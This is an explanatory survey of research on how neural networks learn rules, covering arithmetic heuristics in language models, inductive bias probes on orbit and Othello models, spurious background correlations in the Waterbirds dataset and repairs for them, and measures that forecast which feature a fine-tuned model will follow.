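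In one such experiment, the researchers set all the neurons matching a rule to zero, then tested the model on 100 sums that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the sums that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell less. The model still solved most of the sums, partly because other rules also supported the right answer. In another experiment, they took a single sum and removed neurons for several of the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at the earlier stages of training they examined.

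The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More neurons matched the sums it got wrong, the opposite of what the researchers expected, but together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. A rule may fail to fire on a sum it should cover, or favour the right answer too weakly. Counting the rules that apply to a new sum would therefore not predict whether the model gets it right.

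### Whether the model also calculates exactly

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single algorithm for addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number a by its size together with its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 works like the month circle, with ten last digits in place of twelve months. Each unit is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 7 is at 252°. The angles add up to 468°, which is 108° past a full turn. That is the position of 3, the last digit of 6 + 7 = 13. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

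The two accounts are partly compatible, because a neuron that fires for answers ending in 3 could be responding to a position on the ten-step circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a formula based on these circles, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. But they could not find the step that adds the angles. The position of the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

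The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. The last-digit rule has no exceptions, and combining it with a range of ten consecutive numbers always leaves exactly one answer. A complete set of such rules would be an exact method of subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues' evidence for heuristics is that the neurons fire unreliably and the model makes mistakes that a correct algorithm would not.

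The result may also depend on training and on how numbers are presented to the model. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication that represents the carried digit explicitly when spaces separate the digits of the answer. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings on heuristics, because the training data of large models never forced them to carry systematically. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics predicted models' answers better than the correct comparison rule did, but its methods cannot rule out an exact calculation inside the model.

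### The same sums in words, code and images

A model's accuracy on a calculation can depend on how the problem is written. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of a set of multiplications when they were written as symbols, 97% when written as Python code and 65% when written as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons for all three forms. In each of three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the neurons separately for each form, then kept those that appeared in all three lists.

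The lists overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Llama-3-8B kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced all late-layer neurons except the shared ones with their averages. Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They also took arithmetic problems that the model solved when they were written as code or in words but got wrong when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from the state of a shared mechanism and seldom from the model using a different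 one.

The transfer result is weaker evidence than it looks that all three forms reach the answer by the same rules. The successful run used the same two numbers, and the copied activations came from the last position in the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer. Copying them may therefore just transfer the finished answer, which would show only that all three forms store it in a compatible way.

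On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three forms. The share ranged from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. But many neurons match several families, and the families found in any two forms overlapped by 75% on average. The neurons used therefore change less between forms than their exact roles do. The test didn't include larger numbers, where a range rule learned on small numbers might no longer apply.

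*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) tested a larger shift, from text to pictures of sums, in Gemma4-12B. For each form, it found 22 directions in the activations that controlled the answer. Using one form's directions on the other gave 53.2% of the effect of the other form's own directions, or 91.4% after a rotation and a change of scale. The model thus represents changes in number in nearly the same arrangement for text and images, but along different directions. It reads numbers digit by digit, and the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed describe it poorly. The 11 directions most like those circles recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

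### The inductive bias probe

The experiments described so far looked for rules inside a network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a network generalises when it learns something new. Many rules fit any small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them over others. Vafa and colleagues argue that if a network has learned the laws behind its data, it should generalise from new examples in a way that is consistent with those laws.

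Their simplest case is a lattice, a line of five positions. A sequence starts at position 1 and consists of the moves left, right and stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences labelled in this way.
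3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network generalises by state, every copy should give the two example sequences the same prediction, whatever the labels. Sequences that end in different states should often receive different predictions. The probe therefore scores agreement within a state and disagreement between states separately. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. Unlike the linear probes in earlier sections, this probe does not read activations.

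Vafa and colleagues applied it to five kinds of network trained on the lattice or on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In Othello, the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. All the networks were trained only on lists of moves, and afterward their top prediction was a legal move every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

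| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Training on lattice moves improved both scores of the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. In Othello, the trained transformer did no better than one with random weights on the same board, and it did worse on different boards.

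The trained networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow left, right and stay, so a network can predict the next legal moves without telling these positions apart. Different Othello boards can also allow the same moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they were different. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

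The networks scored low on the probe but still learned other tasks about the board. After fine-tuning, a transformer trained on moves identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on three such tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy, so the networks with better combined scores did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly influences these figures. Either way, they do not support using the probe to predict how well a network will learn a new task.

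### Orbits without Newton's law

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

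F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned this law should need few examples to predict forces. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same method gave Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple comparison model that received the true masses,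 positions and velocities.

The five formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five describe the predictions of one network, so the variation may come from the search that produced the formulas. If the predictions are inaccurate and follow no simple formula, a search limited to short formulas can easily return a different one for each sample. The search worked on the comparison model's accurate predictions, but that does not show that it gives stable results on inaccurate ones.

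### Whether the original network lacked the law

Poor extrapolation after fine-tuning could mean that the original network never learned the law, or that fine-tuning failed to use it. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues released. The network reads each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it has no information about which positions are close together. A linear probe on the trained token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. On a scale from −50 to 50 astronomical units, that leaves a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute r. However, it predicted the next position very accurately, so it must have had precise information about position in some form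 that this probe missed.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, with a single planet, a fixed solar mass and coordinates given directly as numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. Newton's law allows a prediction from just the last two positions:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

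Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, G times the solar mass is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet's last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0), and the formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as the next position, which is correct to three decimals. Johannes Kepler's earlier description of planets as moving in ellipses suggests another method, which is to fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it.

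Which description a probe could read most accurately depended on how much of the past the transformer could see.

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network can therefore predict orbits well, and represent a real law of planetary motion, without representing force accurately. Such a network would fail a test for Newton's law alone. Liu and colleagues did not change these quantities inside the networks, so the results show what can be decoded from the networks but not which law the networks use.

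Fine-tuning can also bypass knowledge that a network has. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks received only code numbers for the cities, but a linear probe could recover a good map from the activations of a network trained on all seven. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. Fine-tuning on questions about angles let the network use the new cities in the other tasks too, but fine-tuning on questions about distances did not.

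When fine-tuning included distance questions, a probe trained on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when it did not. A network that had the invented cities in its training data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the error. Instead, the networks fine-tuned on distances had stored the new cities outside the existing map. Park's test shows that a network can have a good map and still generalise badly after fine-tuning. It does not prove that the same thing happened with the orbits, because Park added new places to familiar tasks, whereas Vafa and colleagues added a new task.

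The inductive bias probe therefore measures the network and the fine-tuning method together. Vafa and colleagues intend this because they want to know how a model learns new tasks. The poor result is the relevant one for someone who plans to fine-tune the orbit network to predict forces. Whether the original network contained the law is a separate question, and the inaccurate coordinates are better evidence about that than the fine-tuning results.

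In Liu and colleagues' tests, transformers that saw more of the past predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than those that used Newton's law, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. They speculate, but did not test, that the transformers using Newton's law would do better in situations unlike the training data. If a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse, for example, the old ellipse would give the wrong path, while a calculation from the forces could include the new pull.

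## Bird classifiers that rely on the background

Researchers had to guess which laws the orbit networks might have learned. They can avoid guessing by building a dataset with two known regularities and later breaking one of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) with Waterbirds, a dataset similar to the cows and camels example. They took birds from one collection of photographs and placed them on backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as albatrosses, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land.

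| Group | Training photographs | Share of the total | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | Wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | Wrong |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 photographs (95%) correctly. Of the birds shown on land, 98% are landbirds, but only 85% of those shown on water are waterbirds, because there are more landbirds overall. The background is therefore most misleading for waterbirds on land.

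Average accuracy hides errors in the small groups. A network that got 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong would lose only half a percentage point of average accuracy on photographs like the training ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst. The background rule scores 0% on this measure. In the test photographs, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, but researchers still weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face.

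A ResNet50 trained in the standard way, to reduce average error, scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. It labelled every training photograph correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised many of those exceptions without learning to classify new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), changes the quantity that training reduces:

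- standard training: the average loss over all photographs
- group DRO: the highest of the four groups' average losses

Once a network fits every training photograph, its average and worst-group training losses are both close to zero, so group DRO works best when something prevents memorisation. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 6.7% for standard training. Standard training's average accuracy was 93.8%, close to what the background rule alone would score.

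### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies birds by their background may have failed to learn what the birds look like, or it may recognise them but give the background more weight. To distinguish these possibilities, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the dataset and tested the resulting networks on birds against plain grey. Their paper lists the four group sizes but attaches them to the wrong birds.

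| Training photographs | Worst group, birds on land or water | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The right-hand column hardly changes. The network trained with the 95% correlation recognised birds almost as well as the one trained without any correlation, but it made many more mistakes when the background was misleading. The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, also did poorly on real ones, so an unfamiliar background can interfere even if the training data contain no correlation. The first three rows are better evidence that the correlation matters, because they differ only in its strength.

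All four networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so much of what they learned about birds may have come from that pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. Even when the digit always matched the label in training and the network's predictions didn't depend on the object at all, a probe could often identify the object from the activations. The probe was much less accurate when the object was a car or truck, the hardest case. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the probe was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the object alone.

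This suggests a cheap repair. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so changing those weights can change the answer without changing what the network has learned to detect. Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure, deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original photographs in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
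3. From photographs not used in training, take all of the smallest group and equally many from each of the other groups.
4. Run these photographs through the frozen layers and record the activations.
5. Fit a new last layer that predicts the bird from the activations, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

They repeat the last three steps with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

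A small example shows why balanced data help. Suppose one activation reports the bird's type and is right 90% of the time. Another reports the background, which matches the bird 95% of the time. Code water as +1 and land as −1 for both, and assume that the two types of bird are equally common and that the mismatches are unrelated. The best weight for each activation is then the logarithm of its odds of being right:

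score = ln(0.90 / 0.10) × bird + ln(0.95 / 0.05) × background = 2.2 × bird + 2.9 × background

A waterbird on land scores 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the network classifies it as a landbird even though the bird itself contributes 2.2 towards "waterbird". In balanced data, the background matches the bird only half the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The same photograph then scores 2.2 and is classified as a waterbird. Adding the two contributions is a reasonable simplification, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

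| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| The same, with the last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |

The average falls by about four points because the background is informative in the training mix. Someone who expects new photographs to have the same mix would do better to leave the network unchanged.

The new last layer is a linear probe for the bird's type. A probe normally leaves the network's output unchanged, but here the probe's prediction is the output, so any information it uses affects the output. The original network also used the bird, as its 93.7% on grey backgrounds shows, but the background too often outweighed it. Since the earlier layers are frozen, a separate probe for the background would score the same before and after the repair, even though the network now makes far fewer mistakes on the worst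 group. So one can't tell from that probe's accuracy whether the network will fail when the backgrounds change.

Reweighting has limits. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the network's last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

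### Better features or better weights

Group DRO adjusts every layer, so its success might come from learning to recognise birds better. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on four image datasets and two text datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks with standard and specialised methods, then retrained the last layer of each on balanced data. If a specialised method had produced better features, its networks should still have outperformed the standard ones after this retraining.

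On Waterbirds, standard training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. Retraining the last layer changed these scores to 91.1% and 90%. Across all six datasets, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points. The benefit of these methods therefore came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features. The features depended more on the architecture and pretraining than on the training method. With a newer pretrained network, standard training and last-layer retraining reached 97% on Waterbirds. Reweighting does not solve every problem of this kind, since the best network still scored only 50% in its worst region on satellite photographs.

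### How an easy feature slows the learning of a hard one

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied the same competition with artificial data that let them set the difficulty of each feature. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of one set of entries, which shows whether that set has an even or odd number of −1s. The spurious feature is the product of a different, smaller set, and it agrees with the label with probability λ. The more entries a product includes, the harder it is for a network to learn.

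Suppose λ is 0.95 and the network has learned only the spurious feature. It gives the label suggested by that feature a probability of 0.95, so its remaining error is 0.05 on 95% of the examples and 0.95 on the rest. The average is 0.095. A network with no spurious feature to rely on would start with an error of 0.5 on every example. The signal that drives learning of the core feature is therefore only 0.095 / 0.5 = 19% as strong. The general formula, which Qiu and colleagues derived under simplifying assumptions, is

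remaining signal = 4λ(1 − λ)

A simpler spurious feature does more harm because the network learns it sooner, so the signal weakens earlier. Even spurious features nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning in the experiments. With unlimited new examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature even when λ was 0.99, but the delay lowered accuracy when data was limited.

Qiu and colleagues also found that mostly separate neurons learned the core and spurious features. When the correlation was strong, the neurons for the spurious feature kept their weights after the network had learned the core one. As long as the network's predictions from the core feature have less than full confidence, giving the spurious feature some weight still lowers the average loss. Retraining the last layer on balanced data worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious feature's neurons,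 as in the bird and background example.

### Repairs with very few exceptions

These repairs need photographs that break the correlation, and such photographs can be scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods on five image datasets, not including Waterbirds. For four of the datasets, the study used only 800 training images, with eight in each small group. The results below are worst-group accuracies. The first three rows come from dataset versions in which 98% of each class matched the shortcut.

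| Task | Shortcut | No repair | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

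Retraining the last layer did better than any other method on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images. Its lower scores elsewhere do not contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, because Delzer and Bender changed the procedure. They reused images from the original training set, so that every method had the same data, and adjusted the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one. In most cases the network already classified all 32 reused images correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. Their networks also started from random weights. The study shows that the repair depends on having enough new exceptions, and collecting them may be the main difficulty.

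Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best overall. It alters each image until the network changes its answer, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct answer has changed too. If strengthening the watermark changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", but the teacher still labels the image "not smiling", the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. In these tests, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method had information that the others lacked.

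Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heatmaps that showed how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. This worked well for the squares but produced no usable groups for hair colour, where the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender. Even with correct group labels, choosing settings was unreliable because the small groups had only two validation images each, so a method's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

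### Generative classifiers

A standard classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, and can stop improving once the background gives it the right answer. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how probable an image is given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

chosen label = the y for which p(x | y) × p(y) is largest

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such a classifier from a diffusion model. They add noise to a photograph, have the model predict the noise once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird", and choose the label that gives the smaller error. Because the model has to account for the whole picture, it keeps learning about the bird after it has learned the background.

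Li and colleagues trained all their networks from random weights and gave them no information about the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for the standard one. It also scored higher on photographs like the training ones, at 96.8% compared with 88.8%. Larger standard networks did not close the gap. In a test on text, training a standard classifier to also model the text, without conditioning on the label, didn't help either.

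The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence that the generative classifier resists shortcuts than it first appears. Li and colleagues found that the classifier's overall and worst-group accuracy lay on the same trend line as those of standard networks, so its better overall accuracy roughly accounted for its worst-group accuracy. On the hair-colour and toxic-comment datasets, however, it did better on the worst group than standard networks with similar overall accuracy.

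In principle, using Bayes' rule also does not prevent a classifier from relying on the background. A perfect model of p(x | y) gives the same answers as a perfect model of p(y | x), and both rely on the background when the bird is hard to see. Any advantage must come from what the two methods learn from limited data. Li and colleagues tested this with a linear generative classifier, the same Fisher discriminant that appears early in the training of image classifiers. When the core feature varied little within each class, the classifier put almost no weight on the spurious one. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the classifier did worse than a standard linear classifier on both familiar and shifted data. Diffusion classifiers are also still too slow for most practical uses.

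### Sensitivity across environments

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for models that are already trained. It requires data from several environments, such as different sites or time periods, and inputs with named features. One environment serves as the reference. For each feature j and each other environment e, the test replaces the feature's values with values drawn from the reference and measures how much the output changes:

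Sⱼ(e) = average of |output after replacement − original output|

The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio compares these changes across environments:

NSRⱼ = variance of Sⱼ(e) / (mean of Sⱼ(e))²

The ratio is 0 for a core feature that has the same distribution in every environment, because replacing its values has the same average effect in each one. The ratio is positive for a spurious feature whose average value moves by different amounts in different environments, because the effect then varies. Vlontzos and colleagues proved that the ratio separates the two kinds of feature when both the model and the data-generating process are linear. For other models, they have only experimental support.

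In a linear model, the ratio does not depend on how much the model uses the feature. If replacement changes a feature's value by an average of 1 in one environment and 3 in another, a weight of 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 1, a variance of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.25. With a weight of 0.01, the changes are 0.01 and 0.03, and the ratio is still 0.25. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the test can detect a spurious feature even when its weight is small. But it also means that the test describes the data rather than the network. The test helps to determine whether a regularity is stable, but doesn't measure how much the output depends on it.

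The test can also miss an obvious shortcut. In the cow and camel example, half the photographs in each of the three data sets show grass and half show sand, and only the pairing of backgrounds with animals changes. Replacing the background at random would therefore have the same average effect in each set, and a linear model that relied entirely on the background would get a ratio of 0. Conversely, if some sites had more waterbirds than others, the test could flag the bird itself as spurious. Both cases break the method's assumptions, but a user might not know that.

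On simulated data that met the assumptions, the test separated the features almost perfectly for five types of model. The results on real data were much weaker. In records of bicycle rentals, Vlontzos and colleagues counted eight of the twelve features as causal, so if seven features were picked at random, 67% of them would be causal on average. The best versions of the test achieved 75%. In data on wine quality, random picks would achieve 55%, and the best versions of the test achieved 57%.

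### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The background of every training photograph |
| Retraining the last layer | The backgrounds in a smaller set with enough exceptions |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | A teacher who labels altered images correctly |
| Generative classifier | No named shortcut, but it works best if the core feature is the more consistent guide |
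| Sensitivity test | At least three labelled environments, with unequal shifts in the spurious features and none in the core ones |

Some other methods try to find the exceptions without group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first network briefly, treats its mistakes as exceptions and gives them more weight when training a second network. This assumes the first network learns the shortcut much earlier than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail when the two features are similarly difficult to learn.

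Such methods can also depend on group labels indirectly, because researchers use validation photographs with group labels to choose the settings. In results that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled, Just Train Twice scored 86.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds with a pretrained network and settings chosen this way. When Li and colleagues tested the method without pretraining or group labels, it scored 32.9%, almost the same as standard training.

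## Forecasting which of two rules a model will follow

In the Waterbirds training set, 240 of the 4,795 photographs show a bird on the wrong background, and each is evidence against classifying by background. Without them, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would both get every training photograph right, so training accuracy would not show which one the network had learned. Testing the network on birds on the wrong background would show this, but the network may be in use before anyone collects such photographs. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier measurements, made either before training or on familiar inputs, that forecast which rule the network will follow on new inputs.

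### Description length and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a mistake that the language model BERT makes after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another. It classifies "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. The fine-tuned model doesn't use who did what to whom, although a probe can decode this from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also favours this feature, since 10% of the training pairs with shared words contradict the shared-words rule.

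Their hypothesis is that two quantities together forecast the outcome. The first is evidence. In their experiments, a target feature always determines the label and a spurious feature usually accompanies it, which allows four kinds of example:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Label | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | (1 − p) / 2 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | (1 − p) / 2 |
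| Absent | Present | 0 | p |
| Present | Absent | 1 | None |

The evidence, p, is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target. When p is 0, both rules fit the data perfectly. When p is 5%, the target rule still fits perfectly, but the spurious rule is right 95% of the time.

The second quantity is extractability, which Lovering and colleagues measure by description length. Imagine two people who both have the same sentences, and one of them has to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The labels go in blocks. After each block, both people train the same classifier on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so the total is

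description length = sum over all labels of −log₂ q

A label costs 1 bit if the classifier is guessing and 0.015 bits if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Here is an invented example with 800 labels:

| Block | Easy feature: probability given to the right label | Bits | Hard feature: probability given to the right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
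| Next 100 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Next 200 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.60 | 147 |
| Last 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.90 | 61 |
| Total | | 116 | | 408 |

After training on all 800 labels, the two classifiers might be equally accurate, and an ordinary probe score would then rate the features the same. But their description lengths differ because the hard feature took longer to learn. Relative extractability is the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's, so a value below 1 means the spurious feature is easier. If the easy feature in the table were spurious and the hard one the target, the ratio would be 116 / 408 = 0.28.

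The probes in earlier sections use fixed activations, but Lovering and colleagues update all the network's weights when they train the classifier. Their measurement is therefore close to a trial run of fine-tuning. It shows how quickly the pretrained network learns each feature while the other is held constant.

They first trained a small recurrent network on strings of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no mistakes once 0.1% of the training strings contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the target's description length was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the training strings contradicted that rule.

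In the main experiment, models learned to tell grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences, using 20 sets of sentences built from templates. In one set, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 2,000 sentences at seven levels of evidence, from 0 to 50%, and recorded the lowest level at which a model was almost perfect.

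The models needed less evidence when the target's relative extractability was higher. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for a recurrent network with older word embeddings and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was much easier to extract than the other feature, the models followed it even with no evidence, so relative extractability predicted which feature they would follow in cases where the labels could not.

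These correlations leave much unexplained, especially for GPT-2. The 20 sets cover only three points of grammar, so they are not 20 independent tests. Lovering and colleagues did not use the ratio to forecast results for held-out sets, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Testing that would require making a feature easier to extract, perhaps by training on another task first, and then checking whether the fine-tuned model relies on it more.

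### Dashes and spaces with their roles reversed

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment using reinforcement learning instead. GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a second model scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 received a high reward for positive text if the target feature was in the prompt and for negative text if it was not. The table shows five of their six tasks.

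| Target feature | Spurious feature | Description length, spurious | Description length, target | Ratio | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
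| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

In the first row, the ratio is 171 / 907 = 0.19. Learning to spot the dash takes about a fifth as many bits as learning to tell whether the number of spaces is even, so GPT-2 is forecast to follow the dash unless the training data provide strong evidence against it. The last row reverses the roles of the same two features. The description lengths hardly change, the ratio rises above 5, and GPT-2 again follows the dash, which is now the right rule. Comparing these rows gives better evidence for extractability than comparing unrelated tasks, because the features stay the same.

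GPT-2 could have met the criterion at 50% evidence, the figure in the first row, without learning to count spaces. Cruz and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient when GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts that contained only the spurious feature. Those prompts call for negative text, as do three-quarters of all the training prompts at 50% evidence. The reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at this point, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had simply learned to write negative reviews every time, which is neither of the rules in the forecast.

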